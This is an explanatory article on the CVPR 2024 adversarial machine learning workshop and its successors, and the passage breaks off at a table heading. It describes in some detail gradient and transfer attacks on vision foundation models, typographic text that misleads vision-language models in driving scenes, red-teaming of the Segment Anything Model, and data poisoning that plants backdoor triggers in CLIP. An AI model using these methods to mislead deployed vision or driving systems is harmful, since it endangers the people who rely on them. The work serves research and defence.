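# The CVPR 2024 workshop on adversarial machine learning and the robustness of foundation models (AdvML-CV)

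## What was the workshop, and what did it set out to study?

The fourth Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision took place in Seattle on 17 June 2024. It was a full-day meeting within the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), a leading yearly conference on how computers interpret images. Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attempts to make AI models fail, and of defences against them. The workshop's theme was "Robustness of Foundation Models". Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and other people reuse for many tasks. Two well-known examples are CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, and the Segment Anything Model, which picks out the objects in an image.

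CVPR (2024) listed the workshop in a track on foundation models. The track's five other workshops were on subjects such as 3D vision and autonomous systems, and none had attacks or robustness in its title.

The organisers explained their theme on the workshop's own CVPR (2024) site: people rely more and more on foundation models, and this has exposed how vulnerable the models are to attack. They invited papers on six topics:

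- the robustness of foundation models
- attacks on computer vision tasks
- ways to make deep learning systems more robust
- the interpretation of robustness, especially in foundation models
- adversarial attacks "for social good"
- datasets and benchmarks for measuring the robustness of foundation models

Submissions were due by 15 March 2024, either as long papers of up to eight pages, excluding references, or as extended abstracts of up to four pages, including references. The organisers accepted ten long papers and four abstracts. They also ran a challenge in which teams altered simulated driving scenes to mislead vision-language models, which process both images and text. A team from Fudan University in China won the challenge (CVPR, 2024).

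The Computer Vision Foundation published eleven of the fourteen accepted papers in the workshop's proceedings, CVPR's *The 4th Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision* (2024). The three missing papers are a study of attacks on vision foundation models by Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues, a benchmark of multimodal models by Chenguang Wang and colleagues, and the winner of the Distinguished Paper Award, by Siyuan Liang and colleagues. Judging by their titles, six of the fourteen papers concern foundation models, including these three, so the proceedings alone make the workshop look more traditional than it was. The other eight are mostly on older subjects, such as attacks on image classifiers, visual tracking and action recognition in video.

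### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, often very slightly, to make a model get it wrong.

Imagine a program that decides whether a small greyscale picture shows a stop sign. The picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The program multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the picture scores +0.6. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every other pixel by the same amount. Nobody looking at the picture would notice, but each change lowers the score by 0.0001, and together they lower it by 1, to −0.4. The program no longer reports a stop sign. The attack works because the changes all lower the score, whereas random changes of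 the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by only about 0.01.

For models in general, researchers state the attacker's task as a maximisation:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y is the right answer and f is the model. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker chooses the change δ, and ε limits its size. In the toy case, ε is 0.01 and the size of δ is measured as the largest change to any single pixel.

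A deep network is too complex for anyone to work out the best δ directly from its weights, so the attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that would make the answer worse. The attacker moves all the pixels a small step that way, trims the total change back to within ε, and repeats. The standard name for this procedure is *projected gradient descent*. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) contrasts it with methods that look for the smallest change that still produces an error. Both approaches rely mainly on computing gradients, and only the loss depends on the application, so essentially the same technique can mislead systems that outline objects, estimate depth, write captions or answer questions about a picture.

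All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker can see inside the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and has two main methods. The first is to send the model many inputs and learn from its outputs. In the *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), an early competition in this field, attacking programs could see a model's decisions on a limited number of inputs of their choice. The second is to compute δ on a surrogate, a model that the attacker can inspect and that stands in for the hidden target, and hope that the altered image fools the target too. When it does, the attack has transferred. Transfer is never certain, but it happens often enough to matter, probably because models with similar training data come to rely on similar features of an image.

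Keeping the bound ε small is one way to ensure that a person would still give the right answer, which is usually what matters in practice. An attacker can also make large, visible changes that would mislead no human. A typographic attack, for instance, places misleading text in the scene, which a vision-language model may read and follow. Backdoors fit the formula even less well, because the attacker poisons the training data to plant a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input later sets off. The 2024 workshop covered both kinds of attack, so it used "robustness" to mean more than resistance to faint noise.

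### Why a shared model matters

Many vision systems now have two parts. A foundation model, the "backbone", turns the image into a list of numbers that describe its content, and a smaller component turns that list into an answer. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* covers models whose lists are 384 or 768 numbers long. Two teams may use the same public backbone for different tasks, such as classifying images and estimating distances.

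The usual attack maximises the loss of one particular task, so the attacker has to know what the task is. With a shared backbone, the attacker can instead target the list of numbers the backbone produces. If a small δ moves that list far from where it should be, every component that depends on it receives a wrong description of the image. The abstract of *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* notes that sharing a backbone has become standard practice, and that researchers have barely explored how attacks on it affect the many tasks downstream. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) takes the same approach to models built on attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs the parts of an image against one another. It concludes that the attack is simple and effective, which points to a risk in relying on a few widespread models.

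Most foundation models are open source, which adds to the problem. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* concentrates on white-box attacks for that reason. Even if a company keeps its own product secret, building it on a public backbone lets an attacker inspect most of the system and use a large part of the target itself as the surrogate, instead of a rough guess at it.

Only experiments can show how far a weakness spreads. If a team retrains the backbone heavily for its own purpose, those lists of numbers will change, and an attack on the public version may become much less effective. Repairs to a shared model can also spread. There was some reason to hope that foundation models would be more robust than their predecessors, since many researchers believed that CLIP handled images unlike its training data better than conventional classifiers did. But that belief rested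 on test sets designed around conventional classifiers, and unfamiliar images are an easier test than an attacker searching for the worst possible image.

### Speakers and organisers

The schedule had eight half-hour invited talks. Chaowei Xiao, Bo Li, Zico Kolter and Neil Gong were to speak in the morning, and Ludwig Schmidt, Florian Tramèr, Tom Goldstein and Alex Beutel in the afternoon. The schedule also set aside two and a half hours for two poster sessions and 20 minutes for the challenge.

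It is hard to establish what the speakers talked about. The organisers labelled the timeline "tentative" and published names without titles or abstracts. CVPR's public page for the workshop has no recording, and no account of Gong's or Tramèr's talk has been found. The best clue is an invited talk that Kolter, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a month earlier, on 15 May 2024, at MLSys, a conference on machine learning systems. Its title, *AI Robustness and Security in the Age of LLMs*, would have suited the workshop, but there is no evidence that Kolter gave the same talk in Seattle.

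The workshop drew on an established community. Of the eight people named, all except Beutel had already been a speaker, organiser or author at one of CVPR's earlier workshops on adversarial machine learning.

CVPR's *The 4th Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision* (2024) lists only one organiser, Aishan Liu of Beihang University in Beijing. Liu also reports having chaired or organised the 2022 and 2023 editions. Liu almost certainly had help in 2024. The official lists for 2023 and 2025 have fourteen organisers each, and eight people are on both, including Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and Philip Torr of Oxford. Much the same group probably ran the 2024 edition, but the overlap does not prove that any particular one of them did. Six of the fourteen papers accepted in 2024 have an author whose name is on the 2023 or 2025 list.

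### The series and its changing themes

| Year | Title or theme | Official number |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Adversarial Machine Learning in Computer Vision | none |
| 2021 | Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems and Online Challenges | none |
| 2022 | The Art of Robustness: Devil and Angel in Adversarial Machine Learning | none |
| 2023 | Art of Robustness | 3rd |
| 2024 | Robustness of Foundation Models | 4th |
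| 2025 | Foundation Models + X | 5th |
| 2026 | Safety of Vision-Language Agents | 6th |

The first edition with an official number was *The 3rd Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision*, at CVPR 2023. Counting back one edition a year makes the 2021 workshop the first and leaves out the one in 2020. This fits the website for the sixth edition, at CVPR 2026, where the organisers referred to the "previous five" workshops. But neither the 2020 nor the 2021 workshop had a number at the time, and people from both later helped to organise the series, so either could be considered its start.

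CVPR's *Adversarial Machine Learning in Computer Vision* (2020) focused on the models themselves. It took adversarial examples as evidence that computer vision works differently from human vision, and aimed to use them to diagnose computer vision's limitations as well as to defend against attacks. The next year's workshop, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems* (2021), put more emphasis on deployed systems such as self-driving vehicles. It held one competition on white-box attacks against defended models and another on "unrestricted" attacks, which make large, visible changes to images. Su (2021) advertised a $100,000 prize pool in *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K*.

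The "devil and angel" of 2022 and 2023 stood for the harmful and useful sides of adversarial attacks. An attack can endanger a system, but it can also expose the system's blind spots before anyone is hurt, or protect private data, which helps explain the topic of attacks "for social good". All four topics in the call for papers from the ArtofRobust Workshop (2022) reappear almost word for word in the 2024 call, so the methods and questions stayed largely the same. In 2024 the organisers added the robustness of foundation models and benchmarks to measure it, though one abstract accepted in 2022 was already about the robustness of CLIP, a foundation model.

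In 2025 the organisers narrowed the focus to foundation models for particular fields, such as driving or medicine. The "X" in "Foundation Models + X" stands for the field, and the topics in the CVPR (2025) call are otherwise the same as in 2024. The 2026 organisers made a larger change by including adversarial prompts, injected instructions and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules) alongside the older changes to pixels. They did so because a vision-language agent looks at its surroundings, reasons in words and then acts, so an attacker can mislead it through its instructions as well as its camera. One of that year's three distinguished papers dealt with injected instructions for coding agents, a topic far from computer vision. The workshop still covered the 2024 question, however. CVPR's *The 6th Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision* (2026)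 includes a paper on how well vision foundation models withstand common perturbations, co-written by Neil Gong, who was on the programme in Seattle.

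## What did the attack challenge ask, and what did the winning entries show?

The workshop's challenge, "Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Vision Foundation Models", ran from 15 March to 20 May 2024 and asked entrants to mislead vision-language models with altered street scenes. CVPR said it chose the subject because foundation models play a growing role in cars. An attacker using misleading textures or camouflage might disrupt how a vehicle perceives its surroundings, predicts what others will do and plans its next move.

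### The task

CVPR invited attacks on image recognition, object detection (finding where each object is) and semantic segmentation (assigning every pixel to a category). But the winning entry, *PG-Attack* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), describes visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about an image. The questions were about the colour, type and number of objects. Perhaps the organisers meant these questions to stand in for the official tasks, since a model cannot count cars without detecting them in some sense. But neither the winners nor the runners-up mention a model having to draw a box or an outline, so the results are evidence about question answering and little else.

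The images came from CARLA, an open driving simulator, and showed cars, pedestrians, motorcycles, traffic lights and road signals. There were 461 images in the first phase and 100 in the second. Fu and colleagues noticed that the red traffic lights were a reddish orange, which might cause a model to answer a colour question wrongly even without an attack.

Judging by the top two teams' papers, the targets were GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images; Qwen-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba; and Imp, a small open model. Anyone can download Qwen-VL and Imp, but Fu and colleagues found that computing attacks directly on large multimodal models took too much memory, so they used a smaller surrogate model.

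Fu and colleagues link to the competition's page on a Chinese AI-safety site. CVPR published the names of the three winning teams, but no scores, prizes, industry partners or number of entrants. Readers therefore cannot tell how close Fudan University's win was or how strong the field was.

### How the score worked

Fu and colleagues give the formula for the final score:

score = average over all images of ASR × (0.5 + 0.5 × SSIM)

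The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the target model gives a wrong answer. The structural similarity index (SSIM) measures how closely the altered image matches the original in brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when the two are identical.

The score multiplies the two parts, so an image that misleads no model scores zero, however faithful it is. Success also counts for more than fidelity, because an attack that reduced SSIM to zero would still earn half the credit for each success.

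If two teams each succeed 70% of the time, one with an SSIM of 0.95 scores 0.7 × 0.975, or about 0.683, and one with an SSIM of 0.65 scores 0.7 × 0.825, or about 0.578. The second team would need a success rate of about 83% to match the first.

The formula gives high scores to changes that cover a small area, even glaring ones. SSIM compares the two images in many small windows and averages the results. If an attacker alters only a tenth of the picture, and similarity there falls to 0.5, the average is still about 0.95. Noise across the whole picture can lower the average much further, particularly on sky and road, which have little detail to hide it. A person would often rank the two attacks the other way round, because a line of text stands out more than slight graininess. The formula therefore did not quite measure what CVPR had asked for, which was "subtle yet harmful images".

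### Fudan's winning attack

PG-Attack combines faint changes to the pixels of important objects with misleading text. To find the objects, Fu and colleagues run a detector over the scene and turn its output into a mask. A second model writes a caption for the picture. They then attack a surrogate of the same general type as CLIP, trained to give a picture and its own caption similar lists of numbers. The attack does the opposite:

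maximise D(E_I(x′), E_T(c))

Here x′ is the altered image, c is the caption, E_I and E_T are the parts of the surrogate that encode images and text, and D is the distance between the two results. At each step the attacker computes a small change δ, and the mask M decides where to apply it:

new image = old image × M + (old image + δ) × (1 − M)

M is 1 outside the chosen objects and 0 on them, so the attack changes only the cars and traffic lights that the questions are about. Leaving the sky and the empty road unchanged limits the drop in the SSIM score.

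Next the team writes false or distracting text over the image, like the viewers' comments that float across videos on some streaming sites, choosing the words to suit the question. The pixel changes presumably make the object harder for the model to recognize, and the text then suggests a wrong answer. The entrants also had to avoid producing images that looked violent to GPT-4V, because OpenAI's content policy would prevent the model from evaluating them.

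Fu and colleagues report that the attack deceived all three targets. They also varied the strength of the pixel changes and the colour, amount and font of the text. Stronger pixel changes succeeded more often, and the text's appearance also affected the success rate. More text helped only up to a point. They present these comparisons as charts and give no final score. Their discussion does not separate the effect of the pixel changes from that of the text, so a defender can't tell whether a filter for written words would stop half of this attack or nearly all of it.

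### The runners-up's typographic attack

The second-placed team, from Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A\*STAR), used only words in its attack. A\*STAR's *Runner-up Award at CVPR 2024 Workshop Challenge* credits the project to Guo Qing and three team members. The resulting paper, *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2024), contains far more numbers than Fudan's.

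Typographic attacks are possible because vision-language models can read text in images. These models learn to convert an image into the same kind of units they use for words, and to predict an answer from the image and the question together. Chung and colleagues suspect that this blurs the line between the contents of a scene and any writing in it. If somebody writes "ten pedestrians" on a wall and the model is asked how many pedestrians there are, the writing matches the question more directly than the people on the pavement do. The attacker needs no gradients, and so doesn't have to find a surrogate model that resembles the target.

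The team had a language model write a short false answer to each question, given the true answer, though they wrote some by hand. They then placed this text in the background of the image or on particular objects. For comparison, they ran two gradient attacks, one computed on CLIP and the other on ALBEF, another model that links images with text. The typographic images had an SSIM, a measure of similarity to the original image, of 0.95, compared with 0.64 for the CLIP attack and 0.69 for ALBEF. After the typographic attack, 7% of the answers exactly matched those given without an attack, compared with 37% and 35% for the gradient attacks.

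The typographic attacks' large lead over the gradient attacks rests on a narrow test. Their results are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for a single model, Qwen-VL, on counting questions. These questions are easy to attack because changing one digit is enough to make an answer wrong. The gradient attacks did better on two other measures, which compare the meaning and wording of answers more loosely, probably because "seven people" is a wrong answer but still closely resembles "five people".

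The amount of text made a large difference. With one false answer in the picture, between 39% and 49% of counting answers still matched, depending on the model. With false answers to several questions at once, only 1% to 4% did. The team also tried adding instruction words, which tell the model to give an answer or join the false statements together. Their effect depended on the task:

| Model | Counting, false answers only | Counting, with instruction words | Counting and object recognition, false answers only | Counting and object recognition, with instruction words |
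|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 4.0% | 7.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| Imp | 3.6% | 8.5% | 16.2% | 12.2% |
| VILA | 3.0% | 9.5% | 14.6% | 8.7% |
| LLaVA | 1.0% | 14.0% | 7.1% | 4.8% |

The figures are the share of answers that still matched exactly, so a lower number means a stronger attack. On counting alone, the instruction words weakened the attack against all four models, but the same kind of words strengthened it against all four in the broader test, where the team put text on specific objects as well as in the scene at large. A model's tendency to follow instructions therefore cannot fully explain why typographic attacks work.

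Chung and colleagues also applied the challenge's metric, using Qwen-VL, Imp and GPT-4. Seven arrangements of the wording and its position scored between 47 and 54 out of 100. If SSIM was again about 0.95, the best score corresponds to a success rate of about 55%. That failure rate is serious for anything connected to a car, but it is well below the 93% one might expect from the counting test.

Results on real photographs were similar. On 1,000 questions about real traffic scenes from the LingoQA dataset, the attack left between 32% and 52% of answers unchanged. Chung and colleagues think longer and more complex answers are harder to alter than numerical ones.

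Aishan Liu, who organised the workshop, is one of the paper's authors. CVPR lists the second-placed team as Nhat Chung, Sensen Gao and Ying Yang, so being an author of the paper does not mean Liu took part in the entry. Guo later became an organiser too, according to CVPR's *The 5th Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision* (2025). The challenge's eligibility rules do not seem to be public, so it is unclear what they required of organisers and their collaborators.

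The third-placed team, eight researchers from Xi'an Jiaotong University in China, does not appear to have published its method.

### From altered pictures to driving

The models in this challenge answered questions about still images and did not control a vehicle, real or simulated. A wrong count of motorcycles in one frame might not cause a steering error, because a working car sees the same object many times as it approaches and may have other sensors. But an error about a red light could matter a great deal even if it lasted only a second or two. The challenge did not measure either effect. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) addresses harm more directly. It proposes an attack that disrupts a driving model's chain of decisions and induces risky scenes.

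The attackers also received each image in advance and edited the file itself, an advantage few people on a street would have. To work on a real object, PG-Attack's changes to individual pixels would have to survive printing, distance, changing light and the car's movement. Text is more practical, because it stays legible under most of those conditions and needs no precise control over pixels. Chung and colleagues edited street photographs so that the words seemed to belong to signs, vehicles or buildings, and the models sometimes gave dangerous advice as a result. The researchers call these "toy experiments" and accept that the attacks could be much less consistent in real traffic. In one case Qwen-VL recommended a fatal action, then reversed itself while reasoning about the danger, which the researchers consider a hopeful sign for defences.

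They suggest three such defences: prompts that ask for more careful reasoning, training that makes a model's answers depend on a special keyword, and software that removes inessential text before the model sees the image. Removing text would probably work well against words floating in the sky. It is harder to apply to roadside signs, because a driving system has to obey a real "road closed" sign and ignore a forged one, and both use ordinary words in a plausible place. The team did not test any of the three defences against its own attack. Fu and colleagues call for stronger defences but do not propose a specific one.

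### The 2026 challenge

Two years later the organisers returned to driving with a harder contest, and this time they published the leaderboards. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) count 54 teams in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge*, but the winners say there were 85. Each phase had 200 scenes, and each scene now had six images, taken at the same moment by cameras facing different ways. The second-placed team says the scenes came from nuScenes, a dataset recorded by real cars, so the contest also moved away from simulation.

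Entrants could alter the images and add text to the end of each question. A language model judged how far the answers departed from the correct ones, and the score for each question was

(100 − correctness) × image similarity × 0.99^(characters added)

Adding ten characters reduced the score by almost 10%, and adding 70 reduced it by about half. Image similarity also counted for more than in 2024, because half of the credit was no longer guaranteed. But the organisers now measured similarity by comparing a model's representations of the images, so adding visible text to an image still carried little penalty. In the winners' own tests, images with lines of text across them had a similarity of about 0.92.

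In phase I the entrants knew the target model, DriveLM-Agent. In phase II half of the score came from a second driving model, Dolphins, which the organisers kept secret. The rankings changed a good deal, with the phase I leaders finishing fifth and a team that had been eighteenth finishing second, though that team had also rebuilt its attack in the meantime. Its results also show that testing locally on a surrogate model can be misleading. One set of adjustments scored 84.2 locally but only 62.4 officially, while an earlier version had scored 65.7 locally and 71.3 officially.

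The same team's tests cast some doubt on Fudan's strategy of changing only key objects. In a trial on 20 scenes, this restriction cut the local score by 16 to 18 points. The team thinks this happened because the model draws on the whole scene, not just the foreground objects. Fudan's mask may still have been the right choice in 2024, when the SSIM measure penalized widespread noise so heavily, but it seems to reflect the scoring rules more than where these models are weak.

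Text in the image still worked. The fifth-placed team wrote short phrases about objects and hazards on all six views, in boxes that took up about 8% of each image on average, and scored 60.6, compared with 36.7 for unmodified images. The models therefore lost more than a third of the available points without any attack, which matters when interpreting every score in the contest. Neither of the 2024 papers states a comparable baseline. When the team added a cue to the question instead of the image, it scored only 37.8, partly because of the penalty for length.

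The winning team, MR-CAS, scored 76.6 by blurring the parts of the image that mattered for an answer and adding meaningless strings of letters, digits and symbols. In its local tests, the judge's correctness score fell to 64.4 with meaningful words, 58.3 with random strings and 54.4 with strings chosen by a search for the most effective ones, apparently with the blur in all three cases. The stronger effect of random strings is hard to explain if typographic attacks succeed by offering a believable false answer. The fifth-placed team, however, found that the choice of phrases changed its official score by as much as 16 points. The two findings are compatible if text both distracts and misleads a model. They came from different tests, though, and the evidence for distraction is weaker because MR-CAS measured the effect on a substitute model.

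The second, third and fourth places went to teams that relied mainly on gradient attacks, with scores from 69.3 to 75.9. A filter for written text would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved, and one that looked only for false statements would also miss the winners' strings. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking whether text in one view agrees with the rest of the scene and with the other cameras, and training models to keep their internal representations stable under attack. The contest did not test those ideas. For future editions, Zhang and colleagues propose a separate defence track, along with video or simulated driving in which a model's answers affect what happens next.

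## What did the papers find about the robustness of foundation models?

Six of the workshop's papers test how robust large models are, but they use "robust" in three senses. The first is resisting an attacker who searches for an input that makes the model fail. The second is handling a change in the data that no attacker designed, such as rain, or sketches in place of photographs. The third is performing well when the task changes, for example from naming the objects in a picture to recognizing how they relate to each other.

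A model can handle ordinary image degradation well but resist attacks poorly. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* uses "robustness" only for resistance to ordinary degradation and calls resistance to attacks "security". It cites earlier research on self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. Many of these models handled corrupted images better than conventional models did, but at least one, DINO, was no more secure against attacks.

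### Attacks on a model's features

In *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) found that an attacker needs to know very little to disrupt a foundation model that somebody has downloaded and used unchanged. A few models account for most downloads, so an attacker can guess which one the target uses, and can attack several at once in case the guess is wrong.

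The researchers, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, concentrated on a component that most such systems would need. CLIP recognizes far more than any one application is about, so a program that identifies pet breeds needs some way to answer "none of these" to a picture of a lorry. An out-of-distribution detector does this by rejecting images that do not resemble any expected class closely enough. The first attack makes the detector reject valid images:

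minimise cos(f(x + δ), f(x)) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the list of numbers, or features, that the model's encoder (its backbone) computes from x. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. As with other attacks on a backbone, the attacker doesn't need to know the task.

Inkawhich and colleagues tested eight popular versions of CLIP on four classification tasks, changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. The most effective attack computed on a single model cut the average accuracy of the other seven to 16% on pet breeds and 27% on a task with 100 classes. When set to accept 95% of unaltered images, the detector rejected 90% of the altered images in the pet task and 55% in the other. An attack computed on two CLIP models and DINOv2, a self-supervised model, cut average accuracy to 4% on pet breeds and 10% on the 100-class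 task.

The attacks also transferred between different kinds of models. Changes computed only on CLIP left a pet classifier built on DINOv2 with 38% accuracy and one built on SWAG with 11%. This suggests that the three models learn similar features, even though they are trained in quite different ways.

A second attack starts from random noise and adjusts it until the model assigns it to a class the attacker chose. A CLIP model that the attacker had not used classified 78% of these images as the chosen pet breed, and 69% passed the detector. They usually scored lower than real photographs, so a stricter detector would catch more of them but also reject more real pet photographs.

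The approach's main limitation is that it assumes nobody has fine-tuned the encoder, meaning trained it further for its new task. For encoders that haven't been fine-tuned, later work suggests the weakness is more general. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* extended the approach to 18 models, ranging from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, and found that it worked across tasks, model sizes and datasets.

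### CLIP on unfamiliar images

CLIP's reputation for robustness was based on tests with natural shifts, which are unmodified images that differ from those in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP, without any training for the task, with ordinary ImageNet classifiers on seven natural shifts, and added three synthetic shifts (such as added blur or an artificial painting style) and eleven attacks.

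One of their measures, effective robustness, allows for the fact that better models tend to do better everywhere:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted images − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

β is the accuracy on the shifted images that one would expect from an ordinary classifier with the same ImageNet score. A positive result means that the model loses less than expected when the images change. The raw accuracies, in percent, show why CLIP scores well:

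| Test images | Standard ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-50 | Standard ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| ImageNetV2 (a new sample collected the same way) | 62.7 | 52.6 | 74.1 | 62.5 |
| Artistic renditions | 35.1 | 60.5 | 50.9 | 77.8 |
| Sketches | 22.2 | 35.5 | 38.1 | 48.5 |
| Hard photographs | 0.8 | 22.8 | 50.6 | 49.4 |

ResNet-50 is an older type of network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, the type that most foundation models now use. The standard ResNet-50 loses 41 points between ImageNet and artistic renditions, while CLIP's ResNet-50 loses none. The hard photographs make CLIP look better than it is, however, because the people who built that test set chose pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Wang and colleagues write that CLIP beat the standard models on every natural shift except ImageNetV2, but their figures support this only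 for the older networks. Among the transformers, CLIP led on just two or three of the seven test sets.

On the synthetic shifts and attacks, CLIP did worse than the standard models by 11.8% on average. Part of that gap reflects CLIP's lower starting accuracy rather than its robustness. Attacks transferred from another network took the standard transformer from about 84% to 80% and CLIP from about 67% to 65%, so nearly all the difference existed before the attacks. Attacks that repeatedly queried the model are stronger evidence that CLIP is less robust, since they cut the standard transformer to about 76% and CLIP to 43%. CLIP was also far more vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a wrong class name is written across the picture. Its ResNet-50 chose that class 40% of the time, compared with 0.03% for the standard version.

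Wang and colleagues suspected that CLIP did well on natural distribution shifts partly because it had seen similar images in training. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so the researchers used the public YFCC100M collection as a stand-in for part of it. When they removed test images that closely resembled any in YFCC100M, accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on a synthetic set, as one would expect if overlap had helped.

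This evidence is only suggestive. CLIP had no lead over the standard models on ImageNetV2, which is a natural shift, so overlap there cannot explain the large gains on sketches and renditions. Removing images with near-duplicates online may also remove the most typical and therefore easiest ones, which would lower accuracy even if CLIP had memorised nothing. The researchers claim only that overlap explains the result "at least in part".

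### The Segment Anything Model

In *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model*, Jankowski, Sobieski and colleagues (2024) tested both shifts and attacks on the same model, the Segment Anything Model (SAM). SAM produces a mask for each object, so they measured the overlap between two masks. They divided the area the masks share by the total area the masks cover, which gives a score of 1 for identical masks.

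For the shift, Jankowski and colleagues used street photographs that other researchers had altered with generative models to simulate bad weather. SAM's masks for the snow scenes had an average overlap of 0.87 with its masks for the original photographs. Night and wet roads scored 0.70 and 0.80, though the paper's text and chart disagree about which score belongs to which condition. Raindrops on the windscreen lowered the overlap further, to 0.39 at night. Jankowski and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that SAM relies more on texture than on shape. Because they compared SAM's masks with each other and not with correct masks, some of the drop may reflect real changes to the picture.

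Researchers tested privacy by checking whether SAM could find a named celebrity in a grid of nine faces, where a random choice would be right 11% of the time. When it picked out faces for "Prince William" it was right 33% of the time, but for "Keanu Reeves" only 4%, and for "Orlando Bloom" it selected every face in the grid. SAM's public code did not accept written prompts, so the researchers used another model, GroundingDINO, to interpret the names, and any ability to recognize celebrities probably comes from that model.

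The pixel attacks were designed to invert SAM's mask of a person in each of 100 pictures. White-box attacks almost always succeeded. A standard gradient method reduced the overlap to 1.4%, and a new method that changes only the most influential pixels reduced it to 1.7%. The new method changed the pictures less in total, but it changed individual pixels by very large amounts. A little random noise undid the new method's results but not the standard method's.

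The black-box attacks failed. One left an overlap of 67% despite visibly damaging the picture, and another, which relied on surrogate models, left 96%. Jankowski and colleagues took this as a sign that large models are hard to attack from outside, but noted that their surrogates were much smaller than SAM. One had about 45 million parameters, compared with SAM's 636 million.

The surrogates do seem to have been the problem. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how to attack models that other people have fine-tuned from SAM, using only the public original. Fine-tuning changes the gradients, so an attack computed on the original pushes the image in a slightly wrong direction. Xia and colleagues added noise to the gradients to favour image changes that work despite this error. The resulting images misled the fine-tuned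 models as well. This also weakens the main reassurance from Inkawhich and colleagues' study, which covered only unchanged encoders.

### Protecting a shared encoder

Encoders of this kind were still vulnerable in 2026. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacked AI-generated image detectors built on frozen (unchanged) versions of the encoders CLIP, DINOv2 and Swin. DINOv2 was harder to attack than the others, which agrees with the 38% accuracy it kept in Inkawhich and colleagues' transfer test. But attacks computed on DINOv2 carried over to detectors with weaker encoders.

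Defences built into a model help. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) presents an attack that outperformed the others tested, but it succeeded only about 17% of the time on average against models with state-of-the-art defences. The test allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels, because with smaller changes every attack would have succeeded too rarely to compare.

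The usual defence of this sort is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. It takes a lot of computation, and Inkawhich and colleagues note that two versions designed for CLIP significantly reduced its accuracy on normal images. They doubt that ordinary users will adopt such methods unless the major providers do first. Users of a vision-language model have even less choice. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, whose frozen image encoder can't be adversarially trained without retraining the whole system.

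The paper therefore proposes changing the image instead. Dithering rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels and spreads the rounding error to neighbouring pixels, which disrupts a finely tuned attack but keeps the picture recognizable. The experiments cover DINOv2 and PaliGemma, on tasks from classification to question answering. Filters like this need little computation and work with any encoder, but many earlier ones failed once attackers adapted to them. CVPR's 2026 workshop published two more defences, ATAC for CLIP and MirrorCheck for vision-language models.

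### Backdoors in image-text models

The Distinguished Paper Award went to a four-page study of backdoors. CLIP is trained on hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs from the web. An attacker can add pairs in which the image contains a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint pattern, and the caption names a target the attacker has chosen. The trained model then matches any image containing the trigger to that target.

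In *Unlearning Backdoor Threats*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in a small version of CLIP by adding 1,500 poisoned image-text pairs to 500,000 ordinary ones. The attack succeeded between 66% and 98% of the time, depending on the type of trigger. Accuracy on clean images barely changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoors.

Their defence, UBT, has four steps:

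1. A clean copy of CLIP flags pairs whose image and caption do not fit together well.
2. The defender trains the poisoned model further on those suspicious pairs, which strengthens the backdoor and makes it easier to detect.
3. The defender keeps the few pairs that the model now matches most strongly, since these are the most likely to contain a trigger.
4. The model unlearns these pairs.

For the last step, the defender estimates how much each token (a word or part of a word) in a caption contributes to the match, to decide which tokens to unlearn. Pairing every selected image with every selected caption provides more examples. Training then minimises the average similarity between these images and texts, which breaks the link the attacker created, ideally without disturbing anything else.

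Liang and colleagues compared UBT with CleanCLIP, an earlier defence that retrains the model on many clean pairs. The results, in percent, were:

| Trigger type | Attack success: no defence | CleanCLIP | UBT | Clean accuracy: no defence | CleanCLIP | UBT |
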